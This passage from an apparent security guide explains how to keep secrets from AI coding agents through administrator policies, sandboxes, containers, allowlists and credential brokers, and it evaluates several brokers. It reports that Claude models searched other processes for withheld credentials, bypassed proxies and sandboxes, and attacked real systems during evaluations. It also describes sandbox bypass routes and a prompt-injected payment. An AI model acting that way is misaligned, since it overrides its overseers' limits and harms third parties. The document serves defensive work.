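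In a second phase, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. Many contained more credentials. According to Wiz, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories from the first phase.

If a company had disabled the launch option, the agents could not have helped the malware, but the malware could still have read the developer's files without them. The option matters more when malicious code can start an agent that has access the code lacks, such as to an online service that only the agent is logged in to.

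### How a setting becomes a boundary

Hossain and Mahmud argue that a limit should be controlled by someone with authority over whoever is doing the configuring. In their harness, the owner decides the agent's limits. On a company laptop where the agent acts with the developer's rights, an administrator would decide them. This requires storing the limit where the agent can't write, and a harness that gives the stored limit priority over everything the agent can write.

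An administrator can store the policy in a file that only administrators can write, or a server can send it to the harness. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that Claude Code supports both methods, as well as device management software that installs policies on company machines. When the policy comes from a server, Claude Code keeps a local copy that the developer may be able to edit, but the next successful download replaces that copy.

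On Windows, Claude Code can also read a policy from a part of the system registry that the user can write to. Anthropic includes this option for administrators who can't write to the protected part. The policy has the same format as the others, but the agent may be able to edit it. Claude Code uses it only when no administrator's source supplies one.

Fixing a value at launch gives limited protection, because it delays a change without preventing it. The harness in Hossain and Mahmud's study reads its configuration only when it starts, so a change made during one session takes effect in the next. Claude Code applies changes to some settings sooner. Anthropic says that if someone edits the lists of folders the sandbox allows, the next sandboxed command runs under the new lists.

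A launch value becomes a boundary if someone else starts the agent and the agent can't start another copy with looser options and the same access. A build server can meet both conditions. The build service starts the agent with options from a configuration the agent can't edit, and runs it in a container (an isolated environment for running programs) that has only the access the job needs. A second copy of the agent would run in the same container and get no extra access.

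A higher-priority settings file can override a setting without changing its stored value. A developer can put Claude Code in strict sandbox mode, in which the harness ignores the model's requests to run commands outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could allow these requests again, even if the developer had disallowed them in their personal settings. Someone who opened a stranger's repository might have lost the protection without noticing. In current versions, a project's settings file can no longer override the developer's choice.

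Anthropic also warns that if a user switches off the sandbox's limits on files and keeps only those on network connections, a sandboxed command could write to the user's settings file and widen its own access for the next run. For this reason, a project's settings file can't switch off the file limits. If an administrator has set any limits on files, only the administrator can turn this protection off.

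### Administrator policy in current products

Anthropic's example administrator policy would suit the online shop. It blocks reads of `.env` and the `secrets` folder, disables the mode that skips permission prompts, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every other source. A developer can disable that mode in any settings file, but Anthropic says only an administrator's policy can't be overridden. Under such a policy, the launch option that the Nx malware used would no longer turn off Claude Code's prompts.

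Whether the policy is a boundary depends first on the developer's rights. Many developers are administrators of their own laptops and can edit the policy file. If the agent can gain administrator rights without someone typing a password, it can edit the file too. Device management software can restore the original on a schedule, but the edited version applies until the next restore.

A company can also have a policy that never takes effect. By default, Claude Code takes its policy from the highest-ranked source that has one and ignores nearly everything in the others. Suppose the shop installs a strict policy file on every laptop, and later someone adds one unrelated setting to the policy on Anthropic's server. The server ranks higher, so Claude Code drops most of the strict file, including its deny rules, without a warning. Its status command shows which source it is using, and since version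 2.1.242 administrators can set it to combine the sources.

Which policies apply also depends on where the agent runs. A session on Anthropic's cloud machines doesn't read policy files on the developer's laptop. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs on Claude Code but doesn't download the server policy from Anthropic's administrator console. A company that uses all these products may need to deliver the same rules in more than one way and check each one.

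If a syntax error makes a policy file unreadable, Claude Code reports the error and applies none of the file. If the file is readable but one entry is invalid, it usually drops that entry and keeps the rest. For a few security settings, it instead applies a strict value until someone fixes the error. For example, if the list of permitted tool servers is invalid, Claude Code blocks all tool servers.

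An administrator's policy for Claude Code governs only Claude Code. It doesn't apply to a different agent, to another program that calls the model, or to any ordinary software the developer installs. The policy can therefore be an enforced boundary for Claude Code's own tools, while other programs on the laptop can still read the password it is meant to protect.

When the user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, single commands can still run outside it by default. An administrator can disable this exception, and Claude Code then ignores both the model's parameter for leaving the sandbox and any settings in the project's files that would loosen it. Anthropic describes two further gaps. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless another setting tells it to quit. Users and administrators can also list commands that always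 run outside the sandbox. If the list includes a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and run it with the user's full access.

There is some evidence that giving an agent a way out of its restrictions leads to mistakes even when it has no need to use it. In a separate experiment, Hossain and Mahmud gave agents a limited set of reading tools and, in some conditions, a tool that switched to a phase with more powerful ones. On 24 tasks that called for reading or for no action, a GPT-5.6 model made two mistakes with the switch available, both by using it when it should have done nothing. Rewording the switch's description didn't change the score, but removing the switch raised it to 100%. Two mistakes are too few to establish a rate, and without the switch the agent couldn't do any task that required writing.

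OpenAI's Codex has an administrator file too, called `requirements.toml`. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* offers to generate policies for Codex and Claude Code that cover permissions, sandboxing, tool servers and network access. PromptArmor also sells help designing such policies. In its ordinary modes, Codex also lets single commands run outside the sandbox if they pass its approval step.

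## Boundaries set by the operating system and the network

An administrator's policy for Claude Code doesn't apply to the other programs on the laptop, but the operating system's file permissions apply to all of them.

### How the kernel decides whether a file opens

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, the memory and the network. Ordinary programs can't read the disk themselves. A program that wants a file sends the kernel a request, which gives the file's path and states whether the program wants to read or write. Linux then goes through roughly these steps, and macOS works similarly:

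1. The kernel looks up the user account and groups that the process runs under. The process can't change these without special privileges.
2. It follows the path down from the top folder and checks that the account may pass through each folder on the way.
3. It reads the file's permissions. One set applies to the account that owns the file, another to members of the file's group, and a third to everyone else.
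4. It applies any extra security rules, such as a sandbox profile. These can refuse a request that the permissions allow, but they can't allow one that the permissions refuse.
5. If every check passes, the kernel gives the process a handle, which the process uses to read the file. Otherwise the process gets an error.

When the shop's account owns the password file, any program running under the developer's account fails at step 3. Most of these checks do not apply to the administrator account.

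The kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, not each time the process reads from it. A process that already has a file open can keep reading it after someone tightens the permissions, and can pass the open file to programs it starts. Restrictive permissions therefore need to be in place before the agent starts.

### A separate account for the agent

In the shop example, the secret had its own account. A company can also give the agent its own account. The agent then can't open anything in the developer's home folder that is closed to other accounts, including login keys and old transcripts. The kernel also stops ordinary accounts from reading the memory and environment variables of each other's processes. Any program the agent starts, directly or through another program, runs under the agent's account too.

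This holds only if other accounts can't open the developer's private files, and some Linux systems have left home folders open by default. As with the shop's account, the agent must also be unable to gain administrator rights or change scripts that a more powerful account runs. The main inconvenience is that somebody has to set up shared access to the project folder for the developer and the agent.

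### A sandbox around each command

A sandbox adds limits to the account's permissions, so it can keep a command from reading the developer's keys even when the command runs under the developer's account. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, the documentation of an open-source framework for agents that handle unpublished security reports, explains how Claude Code's sandbox does this. On Linux, a program called bubblewrap gives each shell command its own view of the file system, which contains only the folders on an allowed list. If the command tries to open a key file elsewhere, the kernel returns an error saying that the file doesn't exist. On macOS, the kernel checks each request against a profile and blocks those the profile forbids. Child processes inherit these limits, so a command can't escape them by starting another program.

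A sandbox's policy determines what it hides. The code editor Zed also runs its agent's commands in a sandbox, but according to Zed's *Sandboxing*, the default policy mainly restricts writing and network access and lets commands read most of the file system. Without a network connection, a command can't send a key to a stranger, but any key it prints still reaches the model's provider.

Both products also have tools that work outside the sandbox. Claude Code's file tools run inside the harness, so Apache Magpie adds deny rules for them. Zed's sandbox covers only the terminal tool and the tool that fetches web pages.

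Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, points out that a sandbox profile describes paths and operations, but a file can move from one path to another. Joshi believes that a profile that forbids reading a file at its usual location must also stop commands from moving the file, or any folder above it, to a location they can read, but has not fully tested this rule.

Project files that the agent writes can also have effects after its command has finished. Zed warns that other programs, such as the editor's code-analysis tools or the developer's own build, can later run these files outside the sandbox. Reviewing the changes before running them helps, but the editor may run some automatically.

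Finally, the sandbox has to be running. If bubblewrap is missing or can't start, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and show a warning, much as Claude Code does by default.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a group of programs their own file system and usually their own list of processes and network connections. The developer's home folder on the host machine doesn't appear inside the container unless someone mounts it there. Programs started inside the container stay inside it.

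The container still shares the host's kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. The boundary also fails if whoever starts the container gives it elevated privileges or lets the agent send commands to the service that creates containers, which usually has far more power than the agent. Zed blocks its sandboxed commands from opening local connections to such services.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program inside it requests files from that kernel and doesn't call the host's kernel directly, so a hostile program that exploits a flaw in the inner kernel gains control of only the virtual machine. Any processes the program starts also run inside the virtual machine. The boundary holds only if the software that runs virtual machines works as specified and nobody has connected the virtual machine to the host, for example with a shared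 folder or a forwarded login key.

Joshi rates containers and virtual machines as the strongest way to limit a command, at the price of maintaining a separate environment.

Shared folders can also weaken a boundary. On Windows, Zed runs its Linux sandbox in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a Microsoft feature for running Linux programs. If the project is stored on the Windows drive, Zed can't guarantee that a path the user approved will keep pointing to the same file, so a command might be able to write outside its limits. Zed's developers tried to exploit this and failed, but they found no documentation that rules it out.

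### A network allowlist

A network allowlist limits where a program can send data. It doesn't hide files, so it matters most when the agent can read a secret. In Claude Code's sandbox, every outgoing connection from a sandboxed command has to go through a local proxy, which forwards it only if the destination is on the list. The same limit applies to child processes and to any program the agent runs. For this reason, Apache Magpie relies on the allowlist to stop data leaving and uses deny rules on particular commands to catch careless attempts.

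The list works only if commands cannot bypass the proxy and every listed destination is safe to send data to. The second condition is hard to meet. Magpie's list includes GitHub and Google's online services because its work depends on them, but anyone can open a GitHub account and receive data there. The Nx malware uploaded its stolen files to GitHub, so a list that permits GitHub would not have stopped the upload.

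Commands that run outside the sandbox also bypass its proxy. Where that risk matters, Magpie recommends a packet filter, a set of rules that the operating system applies to all network traffic. Even then, the harness must be able to reach the model's provider, so an allowlist can't stop a secret in the agent's context from reaching the provider.

### Secrets on the wrong side of the boundary

A boundary controls only what crosses it, so if someone has put a secret on the agent's side, the agent can read it even though every component works correctly. This happens in four common ways.

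The harness may pass on environment variables from the terminal. Apache Magpie addresses this with a small program that starts Claude Code without variables that look like credentials. Joshi recommends removing variables with secret-like names, along with the harness's own key, before each command. Filtering by name would still miss a password inside a variable with an ordinary name, such as one that holds a database address. The API keys that leaked in Dhuri's study had been left in the environment.

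Mounted folders are harder to avoid because the agent needs the project folder to do its job. If the shop's `.env` file is in that folder, mounting the folder puts the file in the container along with the code.

Process memory can expose secrets that are not in any file the agent can open. The harness holds its key to the model service in memory, and the developer's other programs hold other secrets there. A sandbox that restricts access to files but not to other processes might leave these secrets readable.

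On a rented cloud machine, the agent may be able to get a credential by requesting one. Cloud providers run an identity service at an address that works only from inside the machine. If a company has given the machine a role (a set of permissions in the company's cloud account), programs on it can request temporary credentials for that role, so developers don't have to store a long-lived key on disk. However, the service usually identifies the machine, not the program or user account making the request, so an agent running under a separate user account can get the same credentials as the software that needed the role. The credentials expire, but the agent can request new ones.

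The table shows how the four boundaries on a machine deal with each kind of secret.

| Secret | Separate account | Sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key file in the developer's home folder | Hidden if its permissions exclude other accounts | Hidden if the policy blocks reading it | Hidden unless someone mounts the folder | Hidden unless someone shares the folder |
| Variables from the developer's terminal | Hidden if the agent starts with a fresh set | Visible unless the harness removes them | Hidden unless someone passes them in | Hidden unless someone copies them in |
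| Memory of the developer's other programs | Hidden | Hidden only if the sandbox separates processes | Hidden unless the container shares the host's process list | Hidden |
| Credentials from a cloud identity service | Available | Available unless network rules block the address | Often available unless network rules block the address | Available if the virtual machine has a role |

### Hiding secret files that ordinary work needs

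Some programs need their secrets, so hiding every secret is not a solution. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* covers this problem in one of its 30 "decision cards". Each card sets out a choice that a harness builder has to make, the options, and a rule to test. Joshi drew the cards from building a desktop harness called Crewroom and from trying ten others.

The card on hiding credentials divides secrets into those that can be recognised by where they are stored and those that can be recognised by name. Login keys for other machines, cloud logins and tokens for publishing packages are stored in fixed places, and an agent working on a project rarely needs to read them. Joshi's rule is that a harness should hide these places from commands and from its own file tools, in every mode. But environment files and files with "key" in their names are also ordinary project files, so some projects stop working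 if the harness hides them all.

For a project's own secret files, Joshi gives two options and doesn't call either of them right for every harness:

- The harness can let the agent read them when it is working in that project. Tests and local servers keep running, but an agent that follows injected text can read the files too.
- The harness can refuse access or ask the user each time. This is safer, but some ordinary work stops.

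In the shop's project, the tests load `.env`, so if the sandbox hides the file, the agent can't run them to check its correction to the tax calculation. But if the file stays readable, the agent can read the production password. The choice is much easier if `.env` holds only the test database's password.

Hiding files can cause problems even when their locations are fixed. Joshi found that hiding the global configuration file of a version-control tool makes every call to that tool fail. To avoid this, a harness can hide only the part of the file that contains the credential, or leave the file readable but prevent changes to it. Hiding files by name also misses backup copies with slightly different names. Joshi therefore recommends one set of tests that tries to reach each hidden file through every tool and another that runs everyday tasks to see what has broken.

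Crewroom doesn't yet follow the rule about fixed places, which Joshi marks as open. The paper's assessment of Crewroom, which had no independent rater, found that 11 of 30 checklist items held, 14 did not, and 5 remained untested. The card is therefore a useful list of problems to look for, but not evidence of how often they occur in other products.

### Credentials that Claude Mythos Preview took from other processes

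Agents sometimes search for credentials that people have withheld from them. The system card (the safety and capability report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026, describes several cases. When Anthropic's staff used earlier versions internally, the model searched for credentials by examining other processes on the same machine. In several cases it obtained resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including credentials for messaging services, code storage and Anthropic's own API. It occasionally made such attempts after the harness had warned it not to work around an obstacle.

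Anthropic counted "a few dozen" significant incidents in internal use, nearly all from earlier versions. Fewer involved credentials, because the count includes other kinds of incident, such as publishing internal material. Automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single replies from the model). An agent may produce a hundred or more completions in a session, so at a rate just below 0.01%, up to 1% of sessions with 100 completions could include an attempt.

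The attempts were most common when the model lacked access that its task required, or when a bug or outage got in its way. For example, if it needed a messaging service and had no credentials, it sometimes searched for some. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, but Anthropic had not seen the same severe behaviour from it.

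Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, but did not find the problem. It had trouble imitating long sessions on connected computers in its automated tests, and the worst behaviour appeared in those sessions.

Li and colleagues showed that processes under one account can read each other's environment variables. The Mythos Preview incidents show that an agent may use such access without an attacker telling it to. If an agent can inspect another process that holds a credential, it has access to that credential even when its own configuration leaves the credential out.

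Anthropic's later cards from 2026 report similar behaviour, mostly at low rates:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, says the model seemed to circumvent restrictions less often than Mythos Preview. Network limits were an exception. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model tried to get past a proxy that blocked certain websites, and it occasionally succeeded. Anthropic had also used this model less before release, so there were fewer chances to see its worst behaviour.
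- In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 took reckless actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. In test environments it also probed the limits of sandboxes when its task didn't strictly require it.
- The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports no new concerning alignment properties.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes rare workarounds of safety classifiers and broken permission checks, again in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In an outside partner's test, Mythos 5.1 also used a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

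These figures can't establish a trend, because the models did different work and the monitoring may miss attempts. They also come from Anthropic, which makes the models but had little commercial reason to publish the figures.

### A boundary that broke and one that was missing

In two groups of incidents in 2026, agents left a test and broke into real systems, but the two groups resulted from different failures.

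In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI, the agents got out of a restricted environment through a flaw in a component they were permitted to use, then used credentials they found exposed.

Any component that connects a restricted environment to the outside is part of its boundary, so each one adds software that has to work as specified. An agent that gets out of its environment can do more damage if it finds an exposed bearer credential.

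An earlier version of Mythos Preview also broke through a network limit, in this case at a simulated user's request. Anthropic reports that the model got broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services. It then posted details of its method, unprompted, on several obscure public websites. The test computer was separate from the systems that hold the model.

In Anthropic's own four incidents, the agents did not have to break a boundary to reach the internet. They were attempting exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's computer. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open from the start, and the only indication otherwise was a false statement in the prompts that the agents had no internet access. All four incidents took place in evaluations built by the same outside partner.

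Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. These totals can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because most of the transcripts in the wider search came from other kinds of work.

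In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked a real target after being unable to abort its task.

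Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude mistook real systems for part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation as too generous to the models. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the session with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

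The models' poor judgement and the missing boundary both contributed to the incidents. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it also argues that Claude should behave well when other protections fail. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

The two failures need different repairs. OpenAI could fix the flawed component and remove any other connection the evaluation didn't need, but Anthropic's environments had no comparable flaw to fix. A simple test from inside each of Anthropic's environments would have found the problem. Before the agent starts, a small program can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it connects. OpenAI's environment might well have passed that test, since its boundary failed only when agents exploited the flaw.

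The incidents also suggest that an enforced boundary's strength depends partly on the model, because a more capable model may be better at finding bugs in the software that enforces it. As models improve, boundaries that were adequate for weaker agents could need faster bug fixes and a second layer.

### Blocked work, set-up effort and exceptions

A sandbox usually adds little delay. Joshi measured tens of milliseconds per command, plus about 14 milliseconds with a long list of rules. Sandboxes cause more trouble when they stop programs from working. A strict profile can stop programs from looking up internet addresses or connecting to databases, and programs that create their own sandbox fail inside another one. In Zed, sandboxed commands can't change Git's records, so the agent can't commit from inside the sandbox. Zed can limit network access to approved sites, but some programs don't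 work with the proxy it uses for this.

Setting up the sandbox can also take effort. According to Zed, macOS needs nothing extra, but Linux users must install bubblewrap. Some versions of Ubuntu also need a profile that allows bubblewrap to run. Windows users need the Linux subsystem, where network access is either fully open or fully closed. Apache Magpie recommends checking each user's tool servers every three months, because its setup doesn't isolate them.

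When a sandbox blocks a task, the user has a reason to grant an exception. When a command needs more access, Zed lets the user approve it once, for the rest of the conversation or always. Users can also switch off the sandbox for all of the agent's commands. Zed warns that "a disabled sandbox is not a very effective sandbox" and gives this as its reason for balancing security against convenience in the default settings.

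Tight limits may also encourage an agent to look for ways around them, as Mythos Preview sometimes did when its sandbox was too restrictive. A team can make this less likely by working out what a task needs and providing it before the agent starts, for example by adding a software repository to the list of allowed network destinations.

Some exceptions to sandboxing are hard to avoid. GitHub's command-line tool needs a token, which it normally keeps in the user's home folder. Magpie's sandbox hides that folder, so Magpie runs the tool outside the sandbox. The agent's file tools and sandboxed commands still can't read the token file, but the network allowlist no longer applies to the tool, and the agent can use the tool to change or publish things on GitHub. Magpie relies on a person to confirm each request to do so.

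## Keeping the secret out of the agent's hands

In March 2026 an attacker stole an API key from METR, which evaluates AI systems, by prompting an agent to reveal it. METR (2026) reports that the attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. The key worked only for publicly available models, whose developer had given METR the credits for free. METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information.

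A METR researcher had been running agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a web page that should have required a Google login. The researcher had largely left an AI to write the page's software, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login. For several days, anyone on the internet could give the agents instructions. The attacker also added a login key so that they could return to the machine later. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use many credits and it wasn't paying for them. At the time, it also had no way to set a spending limit on the kind of key that used the credits.

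The harness needed the key to reach the model, but the agent never needed to read it. If a broker on another machine had held the key, the attacker could still have sent requests through the broker while they controlled the researcher's machine. But they would have had no key to steal, and shutting down the researcher's machine would have cut them off. A broker on the researcher's machine would have protected the key less well, because someone who can log in may be able to read the broker's files or memory.

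### One push to GitHub, with and without the token

Suppose the online shop's agent has corrected the tax calculation and needs to push the change, which means uploading it to the shop's repository on GitHub. If the agent holds the access token, the push works like this:

1. The agent runs `git push`.
2. Git reads the token from a variable or file that the agent can also read.
3. Git puts the token in the request's `Authorization` header, the part of a web request that proves who is calling, and sends the request to GitHub.
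4. GitHub checks the token, accepts the change and replies.

Any other program the agent runs can also read the token, which is a bearer credential for every repository it covers.

Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines on Anthropic's servers and handle the same push through a broker. Anthropic calls it the GitHub proxy:

1. The agent runs the same command, but Git has only a stand-in credential made for the proxy.
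2. Git sends the request and the stand-in to the proxy, which is outside the virtual machine.
3. The proxy verifies the stand-in and checks the request. For example, it refuses to delete a branch, which is a separate line of changes within a project.
4. The proxy replaces the stand-in with the real token, which Anthropic keeps encrypted on its servers, and sends the request to GitHub.
5. GitHub replies to the proxy, which passes the reply back to the virtual machine.

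A hostile program that copied everything in the virtual machine would get the stand-in, which GitHub doesn't accept. The proxy also refuses API requests for repositories that the user hasn't attached to the session, even if the real token covers them.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) said the proxy allowed pushes only to the configured branch. But Anthropic's current documentation says the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and tells users to set branch rules on GitHub. If the shop relied on the 2025 description and set no such rules, its agent could change the main version of the code.

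The proxy also stops some ordinary commands from working because it rejects requests in GraphQL, a query language that GitHub's command-line tool uses to manage pull requests and issues. The agent has to make those requests another way.

Anthropic chose to keep tokens where the agent's code can't reach them. Giving the agent a token with fewer permissions would be simpler, but Anthropic argues that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, which becomes less safe as models improve.

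### Proxies, signing vaults and virtual files

A credential-adding proxy, such as the GitHub proxy, lets an agent use a service without seeing the credential. The agent names the service, either by making an ordinary web request or by choosing from a list of connections. The proxy checks the destination, adds the credential, sends the request and returns the answer. LangChain and Vercel offer similar proxies for code that runs in their sandboxes.

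Some programs will not start without a credential, so the sandbox may need to contain a fake one. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, describes this setup for agents that run on Google's Gemini service. GitHub's command-line tool checks for a token before it sends anything, so the agent sets the token to "dummy". The proxy then replaces the dummy with the real token in requests to GitHub.

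A company can also run a proxy next to each agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found keys in start-up scripts, `.env` files and configuration files that any account could read. Each agent now runs in a container without keys, and a second container holds the keys and forwards the agent's requests.

A signing vault works with services that accept digital signatures. It uses a private key to compute a signature for a particular message, and the service checks the signature with a matching public key. The private key never leaves the vault, whereas a credential-adding proxy has to send the real secret to the service. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends signing vaults for agents that handle cryptocurrency, where anyone who copies the key can take the money. The key can also be divided among several machines so that breaking into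 one of them is not enough to steal it.

Most API keys are bearer credentials, so a signing vault can't replace a proxy for ordinary online services. The vault has to restrict what it signs. If it signs every message the agent submits, the agent can authorise any payment without seeing the key.

A virtual file suits programs that have to read the secret themselves, such as the shop's tests, which load `.env`. Its contents aren't stored on disk, so a search of the disk doesn't find the password. When a program opens the file, a separate program asks the user for approval before supplying the contents. But once the user approves, the program receives the real password. If the agent can change the tests to print what they load, the password enters the agent's context.

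Docker's proxy can fetch a credential on demand from the password manager 1Password on the user's own machine, while the sandbox receives only a placeholder. By default, Docker keeps the credential for 55 minutes before fetching it again.

### Corvic AI's test of its own vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault made by their employer, Corvic AI. The agent writes code that names a connector, a stored record containing a service's address and secret. The vault adds the secret to requests for that address.

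Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments from inside the sandbox on 27 September 2026. One had a connector for GitHub and the other had one for FRED, a database of economic statistics run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand, and all 16 results matched.

One of the 16 was a request to GitHub that needed a login. It succeeded even though the code that made it had no token. Most of the others looked for places where a credential might have leaked:

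- None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret.
- None of the 12 usual credential files they checked existed.
- The request to GitHub contained no credential when the code prepared it, so the vault must have added the token later.
- Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential.
- OpenAI's API reported that the caller had not logged in, so the vault had not sent it the GitHub token.
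- Requests to two cloud identity services timed out.

The FRED connector failed because the vault was configured to send the key in the `Authorization` header, while FRED requires it in the request URL. FRED's response reported that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure doesn't count against the 16 of 16. Nothing leaked, but a user with a broken connector has a reason to paste the key into the chat instead.

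The experiments are evidence that the basic design worked for one connector on one day. Kenney and colleagues didn't test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address or when an attacker controls the permitted service. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts its secrets, and their search for known token formats could have missed tokens in unfamiliar formats.

### Calls that must succeed and calls that must fail

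A test of the broker needs a positive control (a call that must succeed) as well as negative controls (calls that must fail). Without the positive control, a broken setup could pass. Every forbidden call would fail if the sandbox had no network connection, and no credential would reach an echo service if the broker had stopped adding credentials altogether.

In the GitHub experiment, the successful request was the positive control. It showed that the vault was adding the token, so the token's absence from the echo services is good evidence that the vault sends it only where it should.

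The FRED experiment had no working positive control. OpenAI's reply shows that the sandbox was online, but nothing shows that the vault was adding the FRED key to any request. The key's absence from the echo services in that run is therefore weaker evidence.

The most informative pairs of calls differ in a single detail. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes such a pair for an open-source system that runs each agent in a virtual machine with no network card and gives it only a placeholder for its token. The first test call sent the placeholder to the permitted server in the correct header, and the server received the real token. The second put the same placeholder in a different header, and the system's proxy blocked it, whereas a network fault would have made both calls fail.

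Even a good pair of tests, one positive control and one forbidden call, can mislead if the test conditions differ from ordinary use. In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, Huang (2026) asked an agent to copy a private repository that it shouldn't have been able to reach. The attempt failed, but only because Huang's code editor wasn't connected to the machine. When connected, the editor forwards a helper program that can supply the developer's own GitHub login. A positive control with the agent's own token would not have revealed this. Testers have to repeat the forbidden call with the editor connected, and with any other program that normally runs beside the agent.

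### CapSeal

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that checks the content of a request as well as its destination. The agent opens a session and asks permission for a specific action, such as sending a certain kind of request to one address. If the policy allows it, the broker issues a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and number of calls. The agent then submits its request with the handle. The broker compares the request with what it approved, adds the credential to the request and sends it. Each request also has a number and a timestamp, so an attacker who records one can't submit it again.

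CapSeal also handles SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines and running commands there. The broker runs the approved command itself and returns the output. Jin and colleagues rejected a design in which the broker would only sign the agent's logins, because it is hard to limit what an agent does with a general ability to log in.

The evaluation compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent direct access to the secret. Each test used fixed prompts and scripts, and the HTTP tests used ordinary web requests.

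| Test | Two comparison systems | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP: secret appeared in the agent's output | 100% | 0% |
| HTTP: unauthorised use succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| SSH: secret appeared in the agent's output | 0% | 0% |
| SSH: unauthorised use succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Both: legitimate request completed | 100% | 100% |

Only the HTTP leakage test distinguishes CapSeal from the other systems. In the SSH leakage test and both unauthorised-use tests, the attacks failed even without CapSeal. These tests therefore had no positive control, and their results can't show whether CapSeal would have stopped an attack that otherwise works. For unauthorised use, the observed success rate of zero also has a 95% confidence interval that extends to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials per test.

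The prompts were fixed and asked for the secret, so the 100% leakage rate isn't an estimate of how often a model would reveal a key in practice. Jin and colleagues also describe the two comparison systems only briefly, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

CapSeal raised the median request time by 0.149 milliseconds for HTTP and 0.208 milliseconds for SSH, compared with sending the same request directly. The targets were local and the SSH figure excludes login time, but a request to a distant service usually takes tens of milliseconds or more, so users are unlikely to notice the broker's checks.

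### Harmful requests that the key allows

As with the shop's broker, an agent that never sees a key can still ask for a harmful action that the key allows. Ghosh acknowledges that Tracekit Box controls which services an agent may contact but doesn't assess what the agent sends them.

Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying scores for likelihood and impact. The rating fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for hostile text in something the agent reads, and from 20 to 15 for a connector with too many permissions. The vendor's own staff made these judgements, but the order of the reductions is plausible, since a vault doesn't change what a token permits.

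*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how such a request could happen. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can check whose credential it received, but it can't detect that a stranger's email led to the request.

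Even if a broker supplied the credential in this example, the payment would still go through. A broker that forwards every request the agent makes is therefore a confused deputy, like the compiler Hardy described.

The same gap applies to the METR theft, because the attacker wanted to use models and a broker for that key would have allowed it. A limit on the number of requests, like the one in *Caging the Agents*, could have reduced the loss. Some brokers also restrict the kind of request. In an example from NVIDIA, a proxy lets Claude Code read from GitHub but not write to it.

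Data that the agent fetches through a broker can leak too. The company Pluto Security examined Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for running agents in the cloud, and found that credentials in its vault never entered the sandbox. But the sandbox had unrestricted internet access by default, so an agent could read private records with a credential it never saw and then send those records anywhere.

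### Ways the secret can still get out

A broker can send a secret to the wrong place if it matches destinations too loosely. Users of Claude Code's cloud sessions can store a network secret, which Anthropic's proxy adds to requests for the hosts they list. An entry can cover every subdomain of a website. If the website lets customers run their own pages on subdomains, one of those customers could receive the secret. Naming the exact host avoids this, and users on team plans who aren't administrators can only enter exact hosts.

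Storing a network secret also lets sessions reach the hosts listed for it, with a few exceptions, even if the environment's network settings would otherwise block those hosts. Someone who adds a key for one task therefore gives every session in that environment both the use of the key and a new place to send data.

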